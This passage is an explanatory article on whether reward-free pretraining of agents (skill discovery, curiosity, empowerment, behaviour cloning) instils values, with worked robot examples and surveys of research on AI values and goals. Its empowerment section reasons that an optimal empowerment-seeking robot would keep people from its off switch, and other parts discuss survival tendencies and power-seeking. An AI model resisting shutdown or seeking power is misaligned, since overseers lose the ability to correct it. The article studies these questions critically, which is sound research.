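# Does task-agnostic pretraining of behaviours bake in values before anyone specifies a goal?

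## What is task-agnostic behavioural pretraining, and what would count as a value?

Task-agnostic behavioural pretraining means training an artificial agent to act, or to predict the results of actions, before anyone gives it a task. Robots, game-playing programs and language models can all be trained this way. A robot might spend millions of simulated steps trying out movements, or copy recordings of people at work, and only later learn to fetch a cup. Much of the appeal is that pretraining spreads the cost of training over many tasks. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards for what it does, each task usually starts with an untrained network. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of replicating one reinforcement learning system, the StarCraft-playing AlphaStar, in the millions of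 dollars.

By the time an agent is given a task, it already behaves in some ways more often than others. Researchers disagree about whether these tendencies count as values and how fully later training removes them.

### A robot, a door and some vases

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, described a household robot whose owner asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. Suppose the robot can take either a short route past fragile vases or a longer one with nothing to break.

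The robot's situation at any moment is its state, $s$: where it stands and which vases are intact. An action, $a$, is a step in some direction. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule (in practice a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward, $r(s,a)$, is a number attached to what happens, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

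$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on.

If the short route takes five steps and the long one nine, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the door, then with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 the short route returns $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ and the long one $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The vases don't affect either return. A designer who wants the robot to take the long route has to add a penalty for breakage that lowers the short route's expected return by more than the difference of 0.15. When Shah and colleagues simulated a similar room, the policy that was optimal for the door reward alone walked over the vase.

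If the reward $r$ is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the formula favours neither route. If a robot with no task still regularly goes the long way, something else must be the cause, most likely its earlier training.

### Three kinds of pretraining, and what comes after

In reward-free practice, the agent acts in its environment and learns from an intrinsic reward, a signal computed from its own experience. The signal might be the error in its predictions, which draws it towards whatever it can't yet predict, or, in skill discovery, how easily an observer could tell its behaviours apart. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, a benchmark for these methods, had simulated walkers, four-legged robots and robot arms practise in this way for up to two million steps before any task. "Reward-free" means only that there is no task reward, and designers often add other terms.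 Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, pretrained a humanoid robot's policy that an operator can afterwards prompt with a reward, a pose or a movement to imitate (a behavioural foundation model). During practice the policy learned to maximise

$$F(s,a,z)^\top z + \lambda_D Q_D + \lambda_R Q_R,$$

where $z$ encodes whichever task the operator might later ask for and the first term scores progress on it. $Q_D$ scores resemblance to motion-capture recordings of people, and $Q_R$ carries penalties for unsafe or physically unworkable movement. Those last two terms apply whatever $z$ is. The training favoured human-like movement before anyone had named a task, and did so on purpose.

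A policy can learn by imitating recorded behaviour instead of practising. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to give high probability to the recorded actions by maximising $\sum \log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded pairs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the result an "action model", which predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. If the people in the recordings always walked around the vases, the cloned robot will too, whatever their reasons were. A policy that fits the recordings exactly can also give almost no probability to anything those people didn't do. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained policies on the range of behaviour the demonstrator might plausibly have shown, and later reinforcement learning improved those policies more effectively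 than ordinary cloned ones. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed record, and it is commonly pessimistic, meaning that it assigns low value to actions the data do not cover.

A world model, by contrast, predicts what follows from a state and an action, $p(s' \mid s, a)$. A robot with a good world model can predict that stepping left will knock over a vase, but it has no reason to step right until something ranks the two outcomes. In principle, this is the most neutral kind of pretraining. In practice, the line between predicting and acting is becoming less clear, since some of the systems that *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) reviews learn to predict future observations and choose actions jointly.

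Each route produces a base policy, or a world model from which to build one. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model towards a stated task or standard of conduct. In Laskin and colleagues' benchmark, this meant copying the pretrained weights and training for another 100,000 steps on a task reward, such as one for running. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) distinguishes retraining the weights directly from keeping the pretrained policy fixed and either steering it or adding a learned correction to its output. Steering remains limited by the base policy's failure modes, whereas a correction can go beyond them. So some pretrained behaviour survives fine-tuning because engineers chose to keep it and build on it.

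### Capability, disposition, value

A capability is something an agent can do when its training or instructions call for it. A disposition is a stable tendency to do one thing rather than another when the agent can do both. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using "propensity" for what a system tends to do.

The two need different mathematics. More capability never hurts, so psychometricians model the chance of success on a test item as a curve that only rises, $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ difficulty, $a$ the steepness and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function. With a disposition, too much can be as bad as too little. Offered 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars at even odds or 500 dollars at one chance in a hundred, a reckless agent takes the last and an over-cautious one the first, and both miss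 the best bet. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

so that success is likely only while the tendency $\theta$ lies between $b_l$ and $b_u$. They kept the questions easy, so that a wrong answer would reflect tendency and not inability, and their estimates predicted behaviour on tasks held out of the fitting. Since they had induced the tendencies themselves, by prompting, this validates the ruler and leaves open what training puts into a model.

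Suppose the robot can walk both routes and takes the long one nine times in ten. That is a disposition, but it could just be to turn left at the hall table, in which case the robot would break the vases if they were moved to the left. A value is a tendency to favour certain outcomes across varied situations and means. If the robot values unbroken vases, it should still tend to avoid them when they are moved, and should also tend to spare them in other ways when it can, such as by pushing them aside.

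Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed a choice similar to the robot's in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where they had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small grid mazes. One layout offered two equally short paths, with a key on one of them that opened nothing. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached its destination slightly less often than in the same maze without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). In another layout, where the key's door had been removed, the agent picked up the key in only 17% of runs, though most of its wasted moves were towards it. Because the agent's tendency to go for useless keys varied so much, it looks more like a habit than a value placed on having keys, although the two layouts also differ in other ways.

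### When does a disposition become a value?

On the least demanding account, having a value is just having a stable enough pattern of choice. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two versions, dispositionalism and interpretationism, on which an agent's desires depend on how it is disposed to act. Its example is a language-model agent in a simulated town that invited every resident to a Valentine's Day party and asked them what activities they would like. Little connects those conversations except the goal of holding a party. A supporter of this account would test the robot by observing its choices in many rooms.

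Current language models' preferences are only partly stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairs of outcomes, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes across categories stayed stable, but the implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. By this standard, the models have values about broad categories of outcomes, but their finer-grained values are unreliable.

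Others ask that the choices fit a utility function, a single scale on which the agent acts as if it were aiming high. The theoretical warrant, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, comes from theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage that equate certain axioms about preference with maximising expected utility. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number. Let the vases stand on the left or the right at random, and credit the robot with a utility of +1 for sparing them and −1 for breaking one. Let $\pi_\beta$ be a policy that pursues this utility with a degree of reliability $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best such policy predicts the robot than a coin toss does:

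$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right] - \log \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A robot that takes the clear side 80% of the time scores $-0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$, out of a possible 0.69. The paper's example is a mouse looking for cheese, with the same arithmetic. A robot that always turns left scores zero, because it meets the vases half the time and the supposed utility doesn't help predict its behaviour. The measure therefore separates habit from value, as the definition requires. Oddly, a robot that hits the vases every time also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects only how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident.

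For language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes and fitted each outcome $x$ with a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, so that

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The fit improved with scale. Circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% in the largest of the 23 models, and the team concluded that value systems emerge in a meaningful sense.

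Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, replied that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers, and that the real test is new cases. For example, a robot that makes a detour for one vase should also make it for three. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, ranked from least to most choiceworthy, and checked whether a model's rate of choosing each version over a fixed alternative ever fell as the versions improved. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of these comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini reached 74.3% with reasoning. The test is strict, since one small drop in the rate fails the whole set of seven, but the results suggest that the earlier fits overstated the models' coherence.

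A deeper objection is that too many utility functions fit the same behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse is after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Likewise, the robot may be trying to protect vases or to avoid noise. A vase that breaks silently would distinguish these two explanations, but others would always remain, so an experiment can only show that a value holds across the variations somebody thought to test.

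The most demanding account requires a representation of the goal inside the network that guides action. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) require that this representation form before the action, allow different means to the goal, and last while the agent carries the action out. In a 64-layer coding model they found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose combined output encoded the next step of a program. They copied that output, taken just before the model began the step, into a half-written program in another language. About 87% of the time the model then carried out the same operation in different code. Blocking those 122 heads from reading the task barely hurt performance, which dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked 250, so the encoding they isolated is not the only path. The goals also came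 from the prompt, so these results are evidence for an internal goal but not for values left behind by training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a comparable intervention, in which adding vectors to a reinforcement-learning agent's activations changed its behaviour over entire episodes.

Evidence for a value has to start with behaviour across varied situations, because without it there is nothing for a utility function or an internal state to explain. Internal evidence is useful when fine-tuning has changed the visible behaviour and someone wants to know whether the old tendency is gone or only hidden.

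### Three tests for "baked in"

To say that pretraining has baked in a value is to claim more than that the agent has one. It should pass three tests:

1. The tendency is present before anyone gives the agent a task.
2. The agent can do otherwise.
3. The tendency survives fine-tuning.

Checking for early presence means measuring the base policy and comparing it with the same network after different pretraining or none, since even an untrained network may lean one way by accident. Checking that the agent can do otherwise means asking the robot to take the short route or rewarding it for doing so. A robot cloned from recordings in which nobody took that route may be unable to walk it, in which case its apparent carefulness would reflect a lack of ability. Arghal and colleagues note more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal.

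Survival, or persistence, means little unless we know how much fine-tuning was done and of what kind. Some fine-tuning neither rewards nor discourages the tendency. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, the door reward would be the same for either route, and a robot that kept taking the long one would show only that fine-tuning had not discouraged it. Other fine-tuning opposes the tendency, for instance with a bonus for speed, and survival is then much stronger evidence. This opposition can be unintended. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the plain door reward already favours the short route by 0.15, so it opposes the careful robot a little. In language models, safety training can also fail to oppose the tendency being tested. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added documents about AI systems facing choices over deception and power-seeking, but the safety data in its later training dealt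 largely with misuse and toxic text, which left those tendencies mostly unopposed.

A tendency that seems to disappear during fine-tuning may only be suppressed, and may return easily with further training or in an unfamiliar room. A fair test of whether it survived therefore has to include situations that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

### Neutral abilities or lasting tendencies

One might expect pretraining to give an agent a neutral set of abilities. Xie and colleagues describe its aim as transferable knowledge, meaning good representations and reusable skills from which an agent can quickly build complex behaviour once it has a task. The formula for the return supports this expectation, because it ranks policies by the rewards they collect, regardless of where they started. With enough exploration and training, two robots with different pretraining should therefore end up on whichever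 route has the highest return. Pretraining would then mainly affect how fast they learn. Benchmarks such as that of Laskin and colleagues score how well an agent does after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so they measure how useful the abilities are but can't show whether they are neutral.

On the rival view, pretraining produces tendencies that later training only partly changes. Fine-tuning is often short compared with pretraining. It also starts from the base policy and learns from what that policy tries, so a robot that almost never takes the short route rarely discovers that it earns more reward. Many methods also add a KL penalty, which explicitly penalises moving away from the earlier policy. Tice and colleagues observe that the field focuses on post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant, on the assumption that it starts from a "relatively neutral substrate".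 They contrast this assumption with findings that models resist further training and drift back towards what they learned in pretraining.

The two camps can agree that a leftover habit may persist when both routes give the same reward, since the robot then has no reason to switch. They disagree about what a robot will do if it would get 0.15 more reward by walking past the vases but has a limited number of attempts to discover this. They also disagree about which way that robot will turn when it later enters a room it has never seen.

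## Which behaviours do reward-free objectives favour?

A robot that practises without a task is still trained to maximise an intrinsic reward, and some behaviours raise that reward more than others. Training can therefore strongly favour some behaviours without favouring any task. How strongly it does so depends on which intrinsic reward the designers chose.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

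Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method of skill discovery that researchers call DIAYN, after the title. The policy takes an extra input, a label $z$, and its behaviour under one label counts as one skill. The training program draws a label at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the label and the states the robot visits, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill:

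$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right].$$

$H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. $H(Z)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the skill before looking at the robot, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is what remains afterwards.

For a complicated robot nobody can compute $p(z \mid s)$ exactly, so a second network, the discriminator $q(z \mid s)$, learns to estimate the skill from the state. Putting $q$ in place of $p$ can only lower the expectation. The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. This leaves a lower bound that training can push up from both sides, by improving the discriminator and by making the skills easier to recognise. The robot's reward at each step is the quantity inside that bound:

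$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

With eight equally likely skills, the reward is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ in a state that identifies the skill for certain, and zero in a state where the discriminator does no better than chance. Eysenbach and colleagues also added a small bonus for acting randomly, so a skill has to remain recognisable despite this randomness, which pushes the skills further apart.

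The term $-\log p(z)$ determines whether long or short episodes score higher, even though with eight skills it adds the same 2.08 at every step whatever the robot does. Without it, the reward is $\log q$, which is never above zero, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can. With it, the reward is positive at every step where the discriminator recognises the skill better than chance, so it's better to stay alive. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the term partly for that reason, and noted that designers can drop it where a quick end is desirable. Including or omitting this constant is therefore enough to produce or remove a tendency towards survival before anyone has given the robot a task.

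A simulated two-legged runner known as HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to hop, balance and dive, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not in a straight line. Falling can earn as much reward as running, provided no other skill ends in the same position.

### From postures to movement

Mutual information doesn't depend on how large the differences between skills are. If every skill moved the robot half as far, the score would stay the same as long as the discriminator could still tell the skills apart. A robot can therefore score well by bending a knee ten degrees for one skill and twenty for another.

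Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found much the same in practice. Under DIAYN, their ant learned to strike poses on the spot. On both the ant and HalfCheetah, DIAYN and a related method left the robot closer to its starting state, on average, than random actions did. When they used the learned skills to make HalfCheetah jump hurdles, the results got worse as skill discovery went on, which they attributed to the objective favouring predictable, static behaviour. The original DIAYN experiments did produce walking and running, so the outcome depends on the set-up. One known workaround is to give the discriminator only the robot's position, so that poses no longer count, but then the designer has decided that location matters.

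Their own method, LSD, rewards distance. A learned function $\phi$ maps each state to a point in a smaller space, $z$ becomes a direction in that space, and training maximises how far the robot gets in that direction by the end of the episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^\top z\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le \|x - y\|.$$

The method depends on the constraint (a Lipschitz condition), which prevents $\phi$ from mapping a twitch to an enormous distance. The robot can move far in the smaller space only if its actual state changes by at least as much. Because the displacement is the sum of the individual steps, each step can be rewarded separately, with $(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t))^\top z$.

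The ant now ran far from its starting point in almost every direction. In a version that learned 16 separate skills, five were ways of moving about, six were ways of rotating, two were flips and only three were static poses.

LSD measures distance between raw states, which makes little sense when the robot sees through a camera. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses temporal distance, the fewest steps needed to get from one state to another. The reward has the same form, but the constraint now limits $\phi$ to moving by at most 1 between neighbouring states. In a comparison with 11 earlier methods across five environments, only METRA discovered varied ways of moving about for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that learned from camera images alone. Methods that reward exploration without separate skills mostly produced chaotic, random-looking movement, since a robot can keep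 finding new combinations of joint angles without getting anywhere.

It is disputed whether distance alone explains the difference. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, showed that METRA's way of learning $\phi$ approximately maximises a bound on mutual information, and that its reward for the policy amounts to mutual information plus an exploration bonus. They used this interpretation to build a simpler method, which performed comparably to METRA on six control tasks. On either account, whether the same robot with no task ends up posing or running depends on a choice its designers made for technical reasons.

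DIAYN's reward gives the robot in the earlier example a reason to break the fragile vases, and METRA's largely removes that reason. Under DIAYN, a broken vase reliably identifies the skill at every later step, because the robot's random movements can't repair it. DIAYN doesn't require breakage, since standing in a particular corner would identify the skill just as well. Under METRA, breaking a vase is one step like any other and can't earn more than a step across the floor.

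### Where the skills lie

Experiments on a few simulated robots can't show what these objectives favour in general. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out for mutual information by describing each policy through the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s).$$

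Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are these shares, and the achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners called vertices. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is proportional to $\sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\, r(s)$. This is linear in the shares, so some optimal policy always lies at a vertex. Conversely, each vertex is optimal for some reward.

In these terms the mutual information is the average divergence between each skill and the mean of all the skills,

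$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)\right],$$

and raising it means putting probability only on the policies furthest from that mean. Those policies lie at vertices. The objective therefore favours specialists, each of them ideal for some reward, over policies that divide their time between several states. The theorem doesn't require that anyone would want to offer the reward in question.

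Suppose the robot has access to a kitchen, a hall and an unguarded stairwell that it may fall down, and that a skill can stay in any of the three, ignoring travel time. With three equally likely skills, one for each place, the state always identifies the skill, so the mutual information is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the designers forbid the stairwell, only two places remain to tell skills apart, and the robot can score at most $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, however many skills it has. Allowing a skill that goes to the stairwell therefore raises the maximum score by 0.41 nats, and the formula subtracts nothing for damage from a fall.

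A penalty only partly solves this. If the penalty is $c$ per unit of time in the stairwell and training can adjust how often it uses each skill, the optimal share of time there is $e^{-c}/(2+e^{-c})$. At $c = 3$ that is 2.4%, and no finite penalty brings it to zero.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that unguided skill discovery may teach robots to trip and roll, or lead them into pitfalls and hazardous areas. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) gives the risk of unsafe skills as a reason for adding human preferences. Because a fall can damage a real robot, *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) has the user define a set of safe states by hand and imposes a cost constraint on every skill.

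The skills can also leave out policies that somebody would want. Replace the stairwell with a harmless study, and suppose the robot's wheels slip so badly that each of its three commands only lands it in a random room, with these probabilities:

| Command | Kitchen | Hall | Study | Divergence from the mean of commands 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
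| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Maximising mutual information keeps commands 1 and 2 but drops command 3, which is too close to the mean of the others. Under command 3, the robot spends 30% of its time in the study instead of 10%, so this is the best policy for anyone who wants it there. More generally, Eysenbach and colleagues showed that the objective yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states, under a regularity condition. Adding more labels produces duplicates, even though the number of vertices can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states.

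Their main theorem is more favourable. It concerns the average of the skills, $\rho$, as a starting point for learning a task that an adversary picks afterwards:

$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big]=\max_{p(z)} I(s;z).$$

The adversary chooses the reward $r$. The agent then adapts from its starting distribution $\rho$ to a new distribution $\rho^*$, and is penalised for both the reward it still misses (the regret) and how far it moved. No starting distribution has a lower worst-case penalty than the average of the skills that maximise mutual information.

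In the house with the stairwell, the best starting point spends a third of the time in each place, and the penalty for moving fully to any one of them is at most 1.10. A robot that started with half its time in the kitchen and half in the hall could adapt to either with a penalty of 0.69. But its penalty for moving to the stairwell would be infinite, so its regret would have no limit if the adversary offered a large enough reward for being there. The theorem is neutral in a sense among reward functions, though not among behaviours. It favours practising in the stairwell because it treats a request to go there as just as possible as any other. Designers who are sure that nobody will ever make that request accept an extra penalty of 0.41 on every useful task, and the risk of a fall, to prepare for it.

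The adaptation step is also idealised as one exact gradient step taken directly on the distribution of states, whereas a real agent has to change network weights and explore to find out what the changes do. Eysenbach and colleagues call the idealised step a somewhat unrealistic model of learning on the later task, so the theorem can't be used to predict how much of the starting point a fine-tuned robot will keep.

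### Curiosity

Other reward-free methods train a single policy with no labels. A common choice is to reward prediction error, and Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried it in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. One network learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent's reward is how surprising the outcome turns out to be:

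$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the observation and $\phi$ compresses it into a set of features. (In practice they used the squared error of the prediction.) The agents never saw the game score. Even so, with one choice of features they scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, so the curious agent collects points on the way to being surprised. In a few games the agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often fits the score because designers build games to lead players on from one novelty to the next.

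The agents also learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a life, so dying only sent an agent back to the start of the game. The agents had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there earned little reward. This behaviour resembles self-preservation only while death leads somewhere familiar. If dying had opened a new level each time, the same reward would have favoured dying.

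The best-known flaw in this kind of curiosity is that it keeps rewarding the agent for things that never become predictable. If a television switches to one of ten channels at random whenever the agent presses a button, even a perfect model can't predict the next channel. Each press therefore earns a reward of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ for ever, while a corridor that the agent has learned earns nothing. Burda and colleagues built a version of this in a nine-room maze, where agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the last room. Without curiosity the agents never found it, and with curiosity they usually learned to get there every time. Adding a television that the agent could switch slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. The agents had a task reward throughout, so the experiment shows how curiosity competes with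 a goal more than what curiosity does on its own. It shows that the intrinsic reward can hold an agent back from a goal it's able to reach.

### Control and power-seeking

An agent can also receive a reward for how much control it has. The standard measure is empowerment, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, trace to work by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. For a single step, it is

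$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

the most information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the next state. For longer horizons, $A$ becomes a sequence of actions and $S'$ the state at the end of it. If the robot stands in a hall from which four actions lead to four different rooms, an observer who sees where it ends up learns exactly which action it took, and its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a locked cupboard, where every action has the same result, it is zero. A television that changes at random whatever the robot does also gives zero, although it would fascinate a curious robot. A remote control with four working channel buttons gives 2 bits.

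Klyubin and colleagues sought a drive that would help an organism survive without looking far ahead. In Aubret and colleagues' summary, such a drive could explain why animals try to dominate a pack and why people want money or status, since all of these widen what one can do. This is also why empowerment worries AI safety researchers. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is its own empowerment. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying in the hall for ever is then worth $2/(1-0.95) = 40$ bits, while a robot that is switched off gets nothing. The optimal policy will stay out of cupboards. It will also keep people away from the off switch if doing so loses it less than 40 bits of reward.

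This argument is valid, but it assumes that the robot's reward is its own control, that the off state counts as having no control, and that the robot can prevent the switch-off. It also describes an optimal policy, and a trained network may be far from optimal.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, try to reach a more general conclusion. Earlier work, by Turner and others, explained power-seeking as a means to later reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that it can also come directly from maximising empowerment, with no advantage in reward. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and plans optimally, and from Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning exhaustively. Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's in the long run, under suitable conditions. They then write an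 estimate of the agent's empowerment as

$$-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i) + \mathcal{I},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $\zeta$ the agent's prediction of its own behaviour and $\mathcal{I}$ its actual control over future states. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the first term rises to zero and the estimate goes up.

But the rise in the first term only brings the estimate closer to $\mathcal{I}$. Power-seeking would mean that the agent moves to states where $\mathcal{I}$ itself is larger, which this doesn't show. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments and rely on an example for this last step. In it, an agent chooses between two regions with equal short-term reward, one offering many actions and the other few. An agent that only cares about the reward may be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment picks the region with more actions. That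 is true, but it assumes an agent that already seeks empowerment.

The results of the skill-discovery experiments are more mixed. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that DIAYN can count as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose "actions" are whole skills. If so, Park and colleagues' posing ants are an example of what pursuing control can look like in practice. Sixteen distinguishable poses carry 4 bits, as much as running to 16 different places. The comparison with empowerment is imperfect, because DIAYN makes the most of the options available from the start and gives no extra reward for moving to places with more of them. Still, the example shows that an agent can gain control, in the information-theoretic sense, with very little effort and may not need to acquire anything.

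The predicted behaviour also depends on whose control the reward measures. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power by the range of goals that someone can reach, so a person who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of it. They propose rewarding an AI system according to the power of the people around it, with extra weight on those who have little. They expect such a system to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. A robot with this reward would have a reason to leave its off switch within its owner's reach, because the switch adds to what the owner can do. The argument that predicts power-seeking uses nearly the same mathematics but leads to the opposite conclusion about the switch. Heitzig and Potham's predictions rest on their model and on stylised situations,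 so they are no better tested than the prediction of power-seeking.

### A menu of skills, or a single policy

An obvious objection is that a set of skills only gives someone options to choose from later. DIAYN trains the robot to sit in the stairwell under one label and in the kitchen under another. A random draw selects the skill during training, and somebody chooses afterwards. Eysenbach and colleagues describe several ways to choose, including picking the skill that scores best on the task and fine-tuning it, or training a second policy (a meta-controller) to earn the task reward by selecting a new skill every 10 or 100 steps based on the situation. In either case, the later goal determines which skills the robot uses. By the definitions used here, the stairwell skill is then a capability, and the robot goes there a third of the time during practice because of the random draw.

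This objection is right about any single skill, but no choice of label can remove what all the skills have in common. Every DIAYN skill comes from a reward that favours staying alive, and every continuous LSD skill from one that favours covering distance. The safety penalties in Li and colleagues' humanoid training work the same way. Researchers can therefore look for dispositions in a pretrained set of skills by varying the label and seeing what stays the same. Choosing among skills also can't supply an ability the skills lack. In the house with the slipping wheels, no sequence of the two learned skills puts the robot in the study more than 10% of the time. An outside observer could easily mistake this missing capability for an aversion to the study.

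The objection is much weaker for a single policy, because a curious agent has no label to set. Without a task, it will do whatever it learned to do from prediction error, such as keeping the ball in play or pressing the button on the television. Similarly, a policy trained on its own empowerment would head for the hall before anyone gave it a task. In these cases pretraining produces behaviour that needs no later goal, so it meets the first of the three tests for "baked in", presence before the task. Some agents reached the end of the maze despite the television, which suggests that some can also behave differently.

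It is less clear whether such a tendency is a value. In Burda and colleagues' set-up, a separate network computes the surprise, and the policy only learns which actions used to lead to it. Once training stops, the policy may keep pressing the button out of habit, without any tendency to look for novelty elsewhere. Their experiments with Super Mario Bros. offer a little evidence on this. Agents that had practised on the first level learned the second faster than untrained agents. On the third, where the scenery changes from day to night, only one of the two kinds of curious agent still benefited. But the agents kept receiving the curiosity reward on the new levels, so the results show that they could reuse what they had learned, not that they were curious without the reward.

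Some newer methods are meant to produce more general behaviour. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* trains one policy on goals that the training process sets at the edge of the agent's ability, and the policy learns to explore and adapt over several episodes. Its ability to explore carried over to new objectives, maps and environment dynamics, and it outperformed DIAYN pretraining. A tendency to explore that persists through so many changes would be much closer to a value than a habit of pressing one button. However, the benchmark measures capability, because it scores the agent on tasks where exploring helps. A test for a disposition would have to give the agent a task it already knows how to finish and count how often it explores anyway.

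## How far does recorded data settle behaviour before the reward does?

An agent that learns only from recordings can't try anything out, so it never learns the results of actions missing from the recordings. In offline reinforcement learning, designers label every recorded step with a reward, but in several experiments these labels made almost no difference to what the agent learned to do. Which behaviour the recordings contained and when they stopped mattered more.

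### Why offline learning needs pessimism

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate an action value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. They build each estimate from later ones:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

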